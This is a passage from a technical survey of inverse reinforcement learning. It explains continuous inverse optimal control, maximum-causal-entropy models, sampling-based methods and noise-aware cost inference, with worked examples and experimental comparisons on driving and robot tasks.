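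Ziebart had already described a similar algorithm for problems that are exactly linear-quadratic, in which the unknown is the quadratic reward's matrix. If the true reward isn't quadratic, a matrix fitted around one path is of little use for predicting the reward elsewhere. Levine and Koltun avoid this problem by learning the weights of a general reward function and using its derivatives at the demonstration as inputs to the recursion.

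A standard gradient-based optimiser then adjusts the weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the program computes the features' derivatives along the demonstrations once and then only reweights them. It never works out what an agent with the current weights would do, whereas most earlier methods solve that forward problem every time the weights change.

### Removing the dummy feature

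Levine and Koltun use a dummy feature with weight $\theta_r$ to keep every demonstration at a local maximum of the reward. The feature acts like an extra reward of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_r\|\tilde{\mathbf{u}}-\mathbf{u}\|^2$, which penalizes departures from the demonstrated actions, and it adds $\theta_r$ to every eigenvalue of $-\mathbf{H}$. If the eigenvalues are $-3$ and 5 without the feature, doubling the weight from 1 to 2 to 4 raises them to 1 and 9, both positive, and the search can begin.

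The weight $\theta_r$ has to end at zero, because otherwise part of the explanation for the agent's behaviour is that it prefers doing what it did. Maximising the likelihood alone won't remove the weight, because increasing $\theta_r$ improves both terms of the likelihood by sharpening the peak and reducing the estimated shortfall.

An ordinary penalty doesn't quite work either. Suppose each unit of $\theta_r$ raises the log-likelihood by 6, and the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu\theta_r^2$ with $\mu = 10$. The best compromise is $\theta_r = 0.6$. A larger $\mu$ makes the remainder smaller but never zero, and a very large one makes the weight fall too fast for a stable computation. Levine and Koltun use the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a linear term to the objective as well:

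$$\phi(\theta_r) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu\theta_r^2 + \lambda\theta_r.$$

After each round of optimisation, $\lambda$ becomes $\lambda - \mu\theta_r$. In the example, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the first round ends at $\theta_r = 0.6$, so $\lambda$ becomes $-6$. This cancels the gain of 6, and the next round ends at $\theta_r = 0$ with a moderate $\mu$. In a real fit, the gain changes with $\theta_r$, so more rounds are needed. The method multiplies $\mu$ by ten after any round in which $\theta_r$ hasn't fallen.

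### Linear and Gaussian-process rewards

The simpler variant of CIOC learns the reward as a weighted sum of features. This works well if some weighted sum is close to the true reward, but an observer may know only which quantities matter, not how the reward depends on them. For example, a driver's reward might be an unknown nonlinear function of the distance to the car in front.

For such cases, Levine and Koltun represent the reward as a *Gaussian process*, a method for fitting a smooth function through a set of points. The points are the feature values $\mathbf{f}^i$ that occur along the demonstrations, and the unknowns are the rewards $\mathbf{y}$ at those points. Situations with similar features get similar rewards, and a kernel function measures the similarity:

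$$k(\mathbf{f}^i,\mathbf{f}^j) = \beta\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k\lambda_k(f^i_k - f^j_k)^2\Big).$$

(The full version has a small extra term for noise in the inputs.) The reward in any other situation is $\mathbf{k}\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{y}$, where $\mathbf{k}$ lists its similarity to each of the points and $\mathbf{K}$ lists the similarities among the points. The fit also learns $\beta$ and the $\lambda_k$. If $\lambda_k$ is zero, feature $k$ has no influence, and a prior favours solutions with most $\lambda_k$ close to zero. The prior also keeps the fit from setting the reward to zero at every point. The kernel is smooth, so the chain rule gives the slopes and curvatures that CIOC needs.

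Because the Gaussian process is more flexible, it needs more demonstrations than the linear variant when good features are available. Its reward also returns to zero in situations unlike any in the demonstrations, unless the observer adds linear features that extend to those situations.

### The 2012 experiments

Levine and Koltun's main test used a reward they had written. An agent moves across a plane in continuous steps. The reward has a smooth peak in the centre with four pits around it, and it subtracts the squared length of each step. The learning methods received 25 bell-shaped features on a regular grid, plus the squared step length.

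Levine and Koltun made globally optimal demonstrations by solving the task on a fine grid and refining the result. They made locally optimal ones by starting from random actions and improving them until no small change helped. They tested each method on increasing numbers of demonstrations of one kind or the other, and repeated each test eight times with new starting points.

They scored each learned reward from 32 starting states outside the training data. From each state, they found the globally optimal path under the learned reward and under the true reward, then compared how much *true* reward the two paths earned. The test is demanding for a local method because a reward learned from local optima has to produce good global plans. It doesn't test the overall scale of the reward, because doubling a reward leaves its best path unchanged.

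Both variants of CIOC converged to the correct behaviour with either kind of demonstration, and the linear one needed fewer examples. The grid version of the maximum-entropy method did not converge when given locally optimal examples, however many it received. Part of its error came from rounding states and actions to grid cells rather than from assuming global optimality. The other method compared, OptV, learns the long-run value of each state instead of the reward, and it generalised poorly to parts of the plane that the demonstrations hadn't covered.

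This is good evidence that local demonstrations can be enough to recover a reward that works globally, but the test conditions were favourable. A weighted sum of the supplied features could closely match the true reward, and the demonstrations came from an optimiser, so they lacked the small errors a person would make.

The second task was the planar robot arm, whose reward depends on the position of its tip. Using two links and globally optimal examples, Levine and Koltun compared the grid of features with a much poorer description, the tip's coordinates alone. A weighted sum of the two coordinates cannot represent a reward with a peak among pits, and only the Gaussian-process variant learned the reward from the coordinates. As they added links, CIOC's running time grew moderately and the rewards it learned stayed about as good, while OptV's running time grew exponentially.

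In the last test, people drove a simulated car with continuous steering, accelerator and brakes. From sixteen 13-second examples, the Gaussian-process variant learned three styles: an aggressive driver who cuts in front of others, an evasive driver who goes fast but keeps clear, and a tailgater. Nobody knows these drivers' true rewards, so Levine and Koltun compared the learned driving with human drives held out of the training data, using average speed and the time spent within two car lengths of another car.

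| Style | Driver | Speed (kph) | Time close behind (s) | Time close in front (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| | human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| | human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| | human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

Levine and Koltun describe the match as close. That is fair for the aggressive driver, but the learned tailgater is 15% slower than the human one and never gets in front of another car, while the human evidently overtook occasionally. Overtaking is a large departure from following, so a fit based only on small changes may have had little evidence about when the driver thought it worthwhile.

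### Sampling from the model

Several methods keep the maximum-entropy model but drop the quadratic approximation. They exploit the fact that fitting the weights doesn't require $Z$ itself, only its slope with respect to each weight. For a reward with features $\mathbf{f}$, the slope of the exact log-likelihood is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{u}) - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{f}(\tilde{\mathbf{u}})],$$

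the demonstration's feature totals minus the average totals of trajectories drawn from the model. If the model's trajectories brake harder than the demonstration, the weight against braking should grow. A program that can draw trajectories from the model can therefore estimate the slope directly.

The energy-based method of Xu and colleagues, whose prediction errors on highway driving were much lower than CIOC's, draws them with *Langevin dynamics*. It starts from a simple guess, such as driving straight ahead, and repeats the step

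$$\mathbf{u}_{s+1} = \mathbf{u}_s - \tfrac{\delta^2}{2}\frac{\partial C}{\partial \mathbf{u}} + \delta\,\mathbf{z}_s,$$

where $C$ is the total cost, $\delta$ the step size and $\mathbf{z}_s$ fresh Gaussian noise. The first change lowers the cost and the second keeps the trajectory from simply settling at the minimum. With enough small steps the result is a fair draw from the model. One trajectory per demonstration is enough for each update, because the errors average out over many updates.

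With 64 steps, the sampler took about three minutes per pass through the training data, compared with one minute for CIOC, and both methods made 40 passes. With eight steps, a pass took 40 seconds and the error at three seconds was 0.75 metres, still below CIOC's 0.99. The Gaussian integral therefore had no clear advantage on this task, even in speed. A chain of eight steps probably doesn't reach distant optima, so the improvement need not come from searching more widely. It may come from following the actual shape of the cost nearby instead of a quadratic approximation.

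Langevin steps require the derivatives of the dynamics, as CIOC does. The guided cost learning method of Finn and colleagues works without them, so it suits a robot that handles objects with unknown physical properties. The robot tries out trajectories $\tau_j$ from a known distribution $q$, and the estimate is

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{-c(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for differences in how likely each trajectory was to be sampled. The estimate is poor if $q$ rarely produces low-cost trajectories, but identifying those trajectories requires knowing the cost. Finn and colleagues therefore repeatedly update the cost, improve the robot's controller a little under the new cost, and collect the next samples with the improved controller.

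Finn and colleagues tested the method on a real robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task and a neural network as the cost. The robot placed a dish in a rack in every trial after 90 sampled trajectories, whereas an earlier method with a fixed sampling distribution always failed. It poured almonds into a cup successfully in 84.7% of trials, compared with 10% for the earlier method. Those trials used the controller that the method had trained along with the cost. When Finn and colleagues kept only the learned cost and trained a new controller on it, success fell to 34%. They conclude that for complex skills, the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally. Sampling therefore doesn't guarantee a reward that holds far from the demonstrations, because the samples also come from a limited region.

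Finn and colleagues did not test CIOC. Their approach is still in use, and *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on it, using the same kind of estimate for $Z$.

### A direct comparison on roundabouts

*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses recordings of real cars at roundabouts to compare a new method with CIOC, guided cost learning, and Kuderer's method, which replaces the whole distribution with the single best trajectory. The new method generates a set of plausible trajectories for each demonstration before the fit begins and reuses it throughout. It searches for collision-free paths, smooths them so that a car could follow them, and adds a range of speeds. If two cars are about to meet, it includes some trajectories in which the driver yields and some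 in which the driver goes first.

The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual positions for cars driving alone and cars merging into traffic, along with training times. The "new road" columns show the error after Wu and colleagues applied the learned reward to roads with a different layout without retraining it.

| Method | Alone (m) | Alone, new road (m) | Merging (m) | Merging, new road (m) | Training, alone / merging (min) |
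|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories sampled in advance | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 6 / 5 |
| CIOC | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 60 / 90 |
| Single best trajectory | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1,800 / 1,260 |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 | 40 / 30 |

For cars driving alone, CIOC was almost as accurate as the best method, and the two-centimetre difference is well within the spread of the results. In merging traffic, where a driver chooses between distinct local optima (yielding or going first), its error was twice as large. The method of Wu and colleagues takes both options into account, while CIOC uses only the one the driver took, which may explain the gap. Noise is another possible explanation, since Wu and colleagues found CIOC quite sensitive to noisy data and to the choice of features, with numerical problems in the Hessian.

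The poor result for guided cost learning is weak evidence against importance sampling. The other methods used four or six hand-designed features, while guided cost learning trained a neural network on raw trajectories, with only 80 examples of cars driving alone and 150 of merging pairs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this was probably too little data.

The training times are also hard to generalise from. CIOC took at least ten times as long as sampling here, but a third as long in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues attribute the slowness to computing gradients and Hessians, the step that the linear-time recursion is meant to speed up. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the implementation and on whether the sampler must restart at each update.

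### A few planned trajectories

The planning-based method of Mehrdad and colleagues replaces the integral with a short sum over trajectories that a planner found optimal under earlier guesses at the cost. In their simulated robot-arm test, the sum had two terms, the demonstration and the latest plan. After each proposed change of the weights, the program plans again, and it accepts the change only if the new plan is closer to the demonstration in cost or in features. Bad early plans help the fit because they contrast with the demonstration. With the first weights, for example, the arm goes straight for the target and hits the obstacles.

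Mehrdad and colleagues specified the true costs themselves, so they could measure how much true cost the learned behaviour incurred. With the new method, a simulated point moving through courses with one, four and five obstacles incurred costs within 1%, 19% and 13% of the optimum. Two methods that sample near the demonstration did worse on every course, and one of them always incurred more than three times the optimal cost. On a simulated arm with seven joints, the new method's result was 14% above the optimum after 22 seconds of computation, while the better of the other two was 18% above after 51 seconds.

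They then moved the obstacles and the target. The path that minimised the learned cost now had twice the optimal true cost, but it avoided the obstacles. The path optimal under the true cost hit them. So a low true cost is an imperfect measure of good behaviour when the true cost was tuned for another scene. The study cites CIOC but doesn't test it. Later work applies the method to human arm movements, where no true cost is available. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the weights change during a movement, and *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns from several demonstrations at once.

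### Matching over short horizons

CIOC considers small changes to the whole action sequence, while *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) considers larger changes over a short stretch of time. At each step, the program samples many action sequences of length $K$ around its current plan, runs them through a simulator, and weights them by their cost. The weighted average estimates what a good agent would do over the next $K$ steps, and it replaces the Gaussian integral used in CIOC. The program compares this estimate with the demonstrations over the same stretch, adjusts the cost, takes one step and repeats. The simulator can be a black box, but the program must be able to restart it from any state along the way.

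Xu, Gao and Hsu prove that the errors of the short stretches add up at most linearly with the number of steps, $T$. If the mismatch at every step, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is below $\epsilon$, then the distributions of states that the expert and the learned policy visit differ by less than $T\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. The difference can never exceed 1, so for a task of 1,000 steps the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below two millionths. The experiments are better evidence. They compared the method with three others, not including CIOC. On a simulated hopping robot whose expert demonstrations contained strong control noise, the method reached 96% of the expert's score, while f-IRL, the best of the other methods tested, reached 43%. Without noise, the two scored about the same.

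The horizon $K$ strongly affects both the final score and the amount of simulation needed. On the hopping robot, whose expert scored about 3,220, the score rose quickly with $K = 5$ but stalled at 1,100. With $K = 20$, it passed 3,000 after fewer than a million simulation steps. With $K = 100$, it ended only slightly higher, at 3,083, and needed more than ten times as much simulation.

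## Random transitions: from action sequences to policies

CIOC treats the total reward as a function of the actions alone, so Levine and Koltun restrict it to deterministic dynamics. If wind pushes a car around, the same steering produces a different path each time, and the driver reacts to gusts nobody could predict at the start. The observer therefore has to model a *policy*, a rule $\pi_t(u_t \mid x_{t-1})$ that gives the probability of each action in each state.

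The earlier three-step example, with a cost of $x_t^2 + u_t^2$ per step and best actions of about $-0.615x$, $-0.6x$ and $-0.5x$, shows the problem with evaluating a fixed action sequence when transitions are random. Suppose a car starts in the centre of its lane, at 0. The driver does nothing, and a gust moves the car to 1. The driver then steers by $-0.6$, which brings the car to 0.4, and then by $-0.2$. Each action is the best one for the state the driver saw, but CIOC evaluates the sequence $0, -0.6, -0.2$ from the starting state without the gust. There, the same actions would steer the car away from the centre, so CIOC assigns them a loss of 1.4.

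Putting the recorded gust into the dynamics doesn't fix this. The driver in the model then knows about the gust beforehand and should steer by $-0.615$ at the first step. The real driver did nothing, so the loss is still 0.98.

### Weighting whole paths by their reward

A tempting extension keeps the exponential formula and multiplies it by the probability that the environment produces the path:

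$$P(\text{path}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t r(x_t,u_t)\Big)\prod_t p(x_t \mid x_{t-1},u_t).$$

*X-MEN* (2022), a method for inverse reinforcement learning with constraints, defines its path probabilities this way. The formula reduces to the maximum-entropy model used so far when the dynamics are deterministic, but it describes a risk-seeking agent when transitions are random.

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe option that gives a reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 0 or 2 with equal chance. The safe path has weight $e^1 \approx 2.72$. The two gambling paths have weights $\tfrac12 e^0$ and $\tfrac12 e^2$, which add up to about 4.19. The formula predicts that the agent gambles 61% of the time, although both options have an average reward of 1. It also predicts that 88% of the gambles win, although the true chance of winning is 50%. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP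 Framework* (2024) makes the general point that the best distribution over whole paths may not factor into a policy and the true dynamics.

The cause is easiest to see in the value that path weighting gives to an action. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives it as

$$Q(x,u) = r(x,u) + \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{V(x')}\big],$$

where $x'$ is the random next state and $V$ the value of continuing from there. Exponentiating before averaging lets the best outcome dominate. In the words of *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), the model assumes that the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely. If the losing payoff falls from 0 to $-100$, the predicted frequency of gambling only drops from 61% to 58%. Gleave and Toyer give a similar example with a shortcut that leads to the goal or to a heavy penalty with equal chance.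 Under path weighting, the agent can in effect buy the good outcome for a fixed fee of $\log 2$.

An observer who fits rewards with this formula makes the opposite mistake and overvalues the safe option. Suppose the agent is indifferent and chooses each option half the time, and the observer knows the gamble's payoffs but not the safe option's value. To make the weights equal, the observer must value the safe option at $\log 4.19 \approx 1.43$ instead of 1. More data won't remove this bias, because it comes from the model. A robot that maximised the average of this reward would turn down a gamble worth 1.4 for an option that is really worth 1.

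### Causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 method handled random transitions by averaging exponentiated rewards over future states. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, argue that this is inadequate because future states can't influence earlier actions. They replace the entropy of whole paths with *causal entropy*:

$$H(\mathbf{u}\,\|\,\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_t(u_t \mid x_{t-1})\Big].$$

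This measures how unpredictable the actions are to someone who sees each state as it arises but not later ones. The entropy of the whole path is larger because it also includes the randomness of the environment. An agent maximising path entropy would gamble two thirds of the time even if every payoff were the same, because the gamble leads to two possible paths and the safe option to one.

Ziebart and colleagues choose the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose average feature totals match the demonstrations. The solution is the *soft Bellman recursion*, which runs backward from $V_{T+1} = 0$:

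$$Q_t(x_{t-1},u_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_t,u_t) + V_{t+1}(x_t)\big],$$

$$V_t(x_{t-1}) = \log\int e^{Q_t(x_{t-1},u)}\,du, \qquad \pi_t(u_t \mid x_{t-1}) = e^{Q_t(x_{t-1},u_t) - V_t(x_{t-1})}.$$

The expectation is over the random next state $x_t$. Ordinary dynamic programming would take the maximum of $Q_t$ over the actions. The logarithm of the integral is a softer version of this maximum and approaches it as the differences in reward grow. When there are finitely many actions, a sum replaces the integral.

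The recursion takes a plain average over what the environment does and a soft maximum over what the agent does, whereas path weighting exponentiates both. In the gamble, both options have $Q = 1$, so the agent chooses each half the time, and an observer who sees even choices correctly infers that the safe option is worth 1. The difference between the two models grows with the stakes:

| Safe option | Gamble (equal chances) | Gambles under path weighting | Gambles under causal entropy |
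|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 2 | 61% | 50% |
| 1 | −100 or 2 | 58% | practically never |
| 5 | 0 or 10 | 99% | 50% |

The last row repeats the first with every reward multiplied by five. In the deterministic model, larger rewards only make the agent more consistent. Here they also make the path-weighted agent more risk-seeking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the remedy in terms of probabilistic inference, where the transitions are held at their true probabilities and only the policy varies. This leads to the same recursion.

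Papers sometimes mix the two models. *Diversity in Action* treats a second agent as part of the environment, so it needs random transitions. It introduces its model with the path-weighting formula but then computes with the soft Bellman recursion, and the two agree only if the transitions are deterministic.

Ziebart and colleagues also prove a guarantee for predicting each action from what has happened so far, given the dynamics and the average feature totals. The maximum-causal-entropy policy minimises the worst-case error over all behaviour consistent with those averages, where error is the negative log-probability of the actions. The guarantee doesn't show that the inferred reward is the agent's own.

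Fitting the reward is simple in principle. The log-probability of a recorded trajectory is

$$\sum_t \log \pi_t(u_t \mid x_{t-1}) + \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{t-1},u_t),$$

and if the dynamics are known, the second sum doesn't depend on the reward weights. The observer can drop it and score only the actions, given the states in which the agent chose them.

This also keeps luck out of the estimate. If an agent gambles ten times and wins seven, the average payoff in the record is 1.4, and an observer who matched feature totals directly would try to explain the extra wins. But the probability of the ten choices does not depend on how the coin fell. Gleave and Toyer show that matching features and maximising the likelihood give the same weights for a linear reward, but their proof assumes that the transitions in the data follow the true probabilities, which is only approximately true in a small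 sample.

### Gaussian noise and quadratic rewards

For continuous states, the soft Bellman recursion is usually as hard to compute as the partition function was. It has an exact solution if the dynamics are linear, the reward is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian and additive. Let

$$x_t = Ax_{t-1} + Bu_t + w_t, \qquad w_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma), \qquad r = -\tfrac12 x_t^TSx_t - \tfrac12 u_t^TRu_t,$$

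and suppose that the value of the next state is $V_{t+1}(x) = -\tfrac12 x^TP_{t+1}x$ plus a constant. This is true at the last step, where $P_{T+1} = 0$. Write $M = S + P_{t+1}$ for the total curvature that the next state faces, and $m = Ax_{t-1} + Bu_t$ for its mean. Averaging a quadratic over Gaussian noise adds only a constant, so

$$Q_t = -\tfrac12 m^TMm - \tfrac12 u_t^TRu_t - \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(M\Sigma) + \text{constant}.$$

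The noise appears only in the trace term, which depends on neither the state nor the action. It enters $Q_t$ and $V_t$ equally and cancels in the policy, $e^{Q_t - V_t}$. The rest of $Q_t$ is quadratic in the action, so the policy is Gaussian:

$$u_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(-\Lambda^{-1}B^TMA\,x_{t-1},\; \Lambda^{-1}\big), \qquad \Lambda = R + B^TMB.$$

The value function stays quadratic, with

$$P_t = A^TMA - A^TMB\,\Lambda^{-1}B^TMA,$$

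and the recursion can continue to the first step. Neither the mean nor the covariance of the policy depends on $\Sigma$. In the three-step example, the driver corrects the same share of the deviation in any wind, such as half of it at the last step. The wind changes which states the driver meets but not the response to each one.

The cancellation works only if the noise doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so it fails for human movement, where noise grows with the force applied. If an agent can't observe the state exactly, we also need to model the agent's beliefs about the state.

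Path weighting doesn't share this property. With a noise variance of 1, it predicts that the driver corrects only a quarter of the deviation at the last step, because it models the driver as counting on a helpful gust. If the observer holds the action cost at $u^2$, no weight on the state raises the predicted correction above a third, so the method can't explain a driver who corrects half.

Two of the standard references contain misprints in the recursion, so it is safer to derive it afresh before programming it. Ziebart and colleagues include $R$ in their formula for $Q$ but leave it out of the matrix that the recursion inverts. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the expected value of the next state instead of adding it.

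Ziebart and colleagues tested the linear-quadratic case on a simulated helicopter that had to hover. They made five demonstrations of 100 steps each by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller, then learned a cost function from them and computed the best controller for it. Under the true cost function, this controller did at least as well as the demonstrations and often better. An earlier method, maximum margin planning, did badly because no cost function made the imperfect demonstrations optimal.

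The improvement over the demonstrations is expected. If the learned model matches the average squares and products of the states and actions, it has the same average cost as the demonstrations under any quadratic cost. Removing the randomness from its actions can then only lower that cost. But the simulator was linear and the true cost quadratic, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well the method works when linear dynamics and a quadratic cost are only approximations.

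### Fitting a policy around the recorded trajectory

For nonlinear dynamics and general rewards, the observer can apply the Gaussian solution locally, much as CIOC does. Straub and colleagues use such a method as a baseline for their own. For each guess at the reward weights, a program takes three steps:

1. It linearises the dynamics and expands the reward to second order around the recorded states and actions.
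2. It runs the backward recursion to find the mean $\mu_t(x)$ and inverse covariance $\Lambda_t$ of the Gaussian policy at each step.
3. It adds up the log-probabilities of the observed actions given the observed states.

With $d$ action values in total, the sum is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t\Big[-\tfrac12\big(u_t-\mu_t(x_{t-1})\big)^T\Lambda_t\big(u_t-\mu_t(x_{t-1})\big) + \tfrac12\log|\Lambda_t|\Big] - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

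The two terms play the same roles as in CIOC. Without noise, $\mathcal{L}$ is the CIOC likelihood with linearised dynamics. The fit can still fail where the reward curves upward.

Gusts require some care in the first step. The recorded state $x_t$ contains the gust $w_t = x_t - F(x_{t-1},u_t)$, which the agent hadn't seen when choosing $u_t$. If $\delta x$ and $\delta u$ are small departures from the record, the expected departure of the next state is

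$$\mathbb{E}[\delta x_t] = A_t\,\delta x_{t-1} + B_t\,\delta u_t - w_t.$$

A program that omits the last term treats the agent as if it could foresee the random transitions. It would again report the false loss of 0.98 for the driver who met a gust in the first step. Including the term gives the correct loss of zero.

Expanding around the record avoids solving the agent's whole planning problem, which normally takes many rounds of linearising and replanning. Straub and colleagues compared this shortcut with expanding around a solver's trajectory, using a simulated arm that reaches for a target. The estimates were similar, except when the program differentiated through every round of the solver, which was numerically unstable. The shortcut took 129 seconds and the two stable alternatives took 103 and 243, so the shortcut wasn't clearly faster. The agreement is reassuring, but a short reach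 probably has only one sensible solution, and the choice of expansion point matters more when there are several.

### What the local fit misses

Large noise can carry the system from one peak to another. Suppose a driver has to pass through one of two gates, at $-1$ and $1$, and the penalty is the squared distance to the nearer one. The car is heading for $-0.2$, and the wind will shift it by a random amount with standard deviation 0.5. If the car ends up near the left gate, an expansion around the record only includes that gate. Moving the aim to the right then appears to raise the expected penalty by 1.6 per unit of distance, but the true figure is 0.22, because the wind may well take the car to the other gate anyway. A sensible driver therefore hardly steers, and an observer who relies on the expansion concludes that the driver cares little about the gates. In the roughly one third of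 cases where the car crosses to the right-hand side, the observer would expect the driver to steer in the opposite direction.

Ignoring distant peaks helped with the driver on the poor route, who might not have known about the better road. But here the driver knows about both gates and relies on the second one.

Even around a single peak, the reward's curvature may change within the range of the noise. Suppose a road has a drop on its right-hand side, and a driver at position $x$ gets the reward $x - e^x$, because moving right shortens the route but brings the car closer to the drop. Without wind, the best position is 0. If the wind adds a shift with standard deviation 1, the average of the exponential grows by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, and the best position to aim for is $-0.5$. The local model can't represent this safety margin because a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere. Even an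 observer who knew the intended position and expanded the reward there would estimate the weight on the drop as 1.65 instead of 1, mistaking caution in the wind for a stronger dislike of the drop.

The soft Bellman recursion assumes that the agent cares only about average reward, but many people dislike risk. An agent who does might value the gamble at $-\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-v}]$, where $v$ is the payoff, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The gamble is worth 0.57 to this agent, who takes it 39% of the time. An observer who assumes causal entropy would infer that the safe option is worth 1.43 to the agent, which is the same error that path weighting makes with a risk-neutral agent.

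Varying the noise can reveal this mistake in a linear-quadratic problem. A risk-neutral driver corrects half the deviation at the last step, however strong the wind is. A driver with the risk aversion just described corrects two thirds of it when the noise variance is 0.25, and more when the wind is stronger.

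## Noise that depends on the action, and agents that see imperfectly

In human movement, noise grows with the force applied. A person can reduce it by moving gently, so the best policy depends on the noise. People also have only noisy information about their limbs and targets. An observer who ignores either fact will misjudge the person's reward function.

### How noise changes the inferred cost

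Consider the last step of the lane-keeping example again, now with an effort weight $r$ and with noise proportional to the steering action, which is called *signal-dependent noise*:

$$x' = x + u + \sigma\varepsilon u, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad \text{cost} = (x')^2 + ru^2.$$

The expected cost is $(x+u)^2 + (r+\sigma^2)u^2$. The noise therefore adds $\sigma^2$ to the effort weight $r$, and the best action is $u = -x/(1+r+\sigma^2)$. If $r = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the driver corrects 44% of the deviation instead of 50%, and an observer who assumes noise of a fixed size infers an effort weight of 1.25. The relative error is much larger when the true weight is small. If the true weight is 0.01, the observer infers 0.26, which is 26 times the true value.

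A longer record contains some evidence against the wrong explanation, a weight of 1.25 with fixed noise. With two steps left, a driver with $r = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ corrects 53% of the deviation, while the wrong explanation predicts 55%. The scatter in the corrections is more informative, because large corrections miss by more than small ones.

Signal-dependent noise also favours spreading a movement over several steps. Moving one unit in a single step leaves an error with standard deviation 0.5, while taking four equal steps reduces it to 0.25. Engineers also have to allow for this noise when they design controllers. *Anomaly Detection Under Multiplicative Noise Model Uncertainty* (2021) notes that it is easy to find systems that become unstable under a controller designed for fixed noise.

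In the human reaching model of *Dissociable Effects of Urgency and Evidence Accumulation during Reaching*, however, adding signal-dependent noise changed the simulated behaviour very little. Ignoring such noise can still bias the effort weight recovered from demonstrations. In the one-step example, a weight of 0.01 with proportional noise predicts exactly the same average correction as a weight of 0.26 with fixed noise.

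### The agent's problem and the experimenter's problem

Poor vision can also look like a dislike of effort. Suppose a driver knows from experience that the car's position varies around the centre with variance 1, and sees the position with noise of variance 1. The best estimate of the deviation is half the deviation the driver sees. With $r = 1$ and fixed motor noise, the driver corrects half the estimated deviation, which is on average a quarter of the real one. An observer who assumes perfect vision would infer an effort weight of 3 instead of 1.

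There are two inference problems here. The agent has to estimate the state from noisy observations in order to act. The experimenter has to estimate the agent's costs from the recorded states, without access to the agent's observations or beliefs. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, solve the second problem for linear dynamics and quadratic costs. With one signal-dependent noise source of each kind, and with $u_t$ now the action taken in state $x_t$, their model is

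$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + \xi_t + \varepsilon_t Cu_t, \qquad y_t = Hx_t + \omega_t + \varepsilon'_t Dx_t.$$

Here $y_t$ is the agent's observation, $\xi_t$ and $\omega_t$ are Gaussian noise of fixed size, and $\varepsilon_t$ and $\varepsilon'_t$ are standard Gaussian numbers. The last term makes perception less precise for larger quantities, as it is in people. The agent keeps a running estimate $b_t$ of the state, its belief, and acts on it:

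$$b_{t+1} = Ab_t + Bu_t + K_t(y_t - Hb_t), \qquad u_t = -L_tb_t.$$

The filter gain $K_t$ sets how far a new observation shifts the estimate, and the control gain $L_t$ sets how strongly the agent responds to it.

If all the noise has a fixed size, the agent can compute the control gains and filter gains separately. Signal-dependent noise links them because stronger actions make the next state less certain, and how much this hurts depends on how well the agent can see the result. Schultheis and colleagues use an iterative solution that Emanuel Todorov published in 2005. A backward pass finds the best control gains for fixed filter gains, then a forward pass finds the best filter gains for those control gains, and the two passes repeat. The formula for $L_t$ adds a term for the action-dependent noise to the effort cost, just as $\sigma^2$ was added to $r$ above.

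This solution covers only agents that update their estimates linearly. *Robust Data-Driven Output Feedback Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2022) points out that the state is no longer Gaussian under such noise, so a linear filter may not be the best. Karg, Hess and colleagues write in *Bi-Level-Based Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control* (2023) that the exact optimum for an agent with partial information is still unknown. The choice of approximation may not matter much, since two alternatives they tried changed the average cost by only about 1%.

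### Tracking a hidden belief

Substituting the agent's rules into the dynamics shows how the state and the belief evolve together:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x_{t+1} \\ b_{t+1} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} A & -(B+\varepsilon_tC)L_t \\ K_t(H+\varepsilon'_tD) & A-BL_t-K_tH \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x_t \\ b_t \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} \xi_t \\ K_t\omega_t \end{bmatrix}.$$

An experimenter who knew both $x_t$ and the agent's belief $b_t$ could ignore everything earlier, but the belief is hidden, and all the earlier states contain evidence about it. Schultheis and colleagues therefore keep a Gaussian distribution over $b_t$ and update it at every step.

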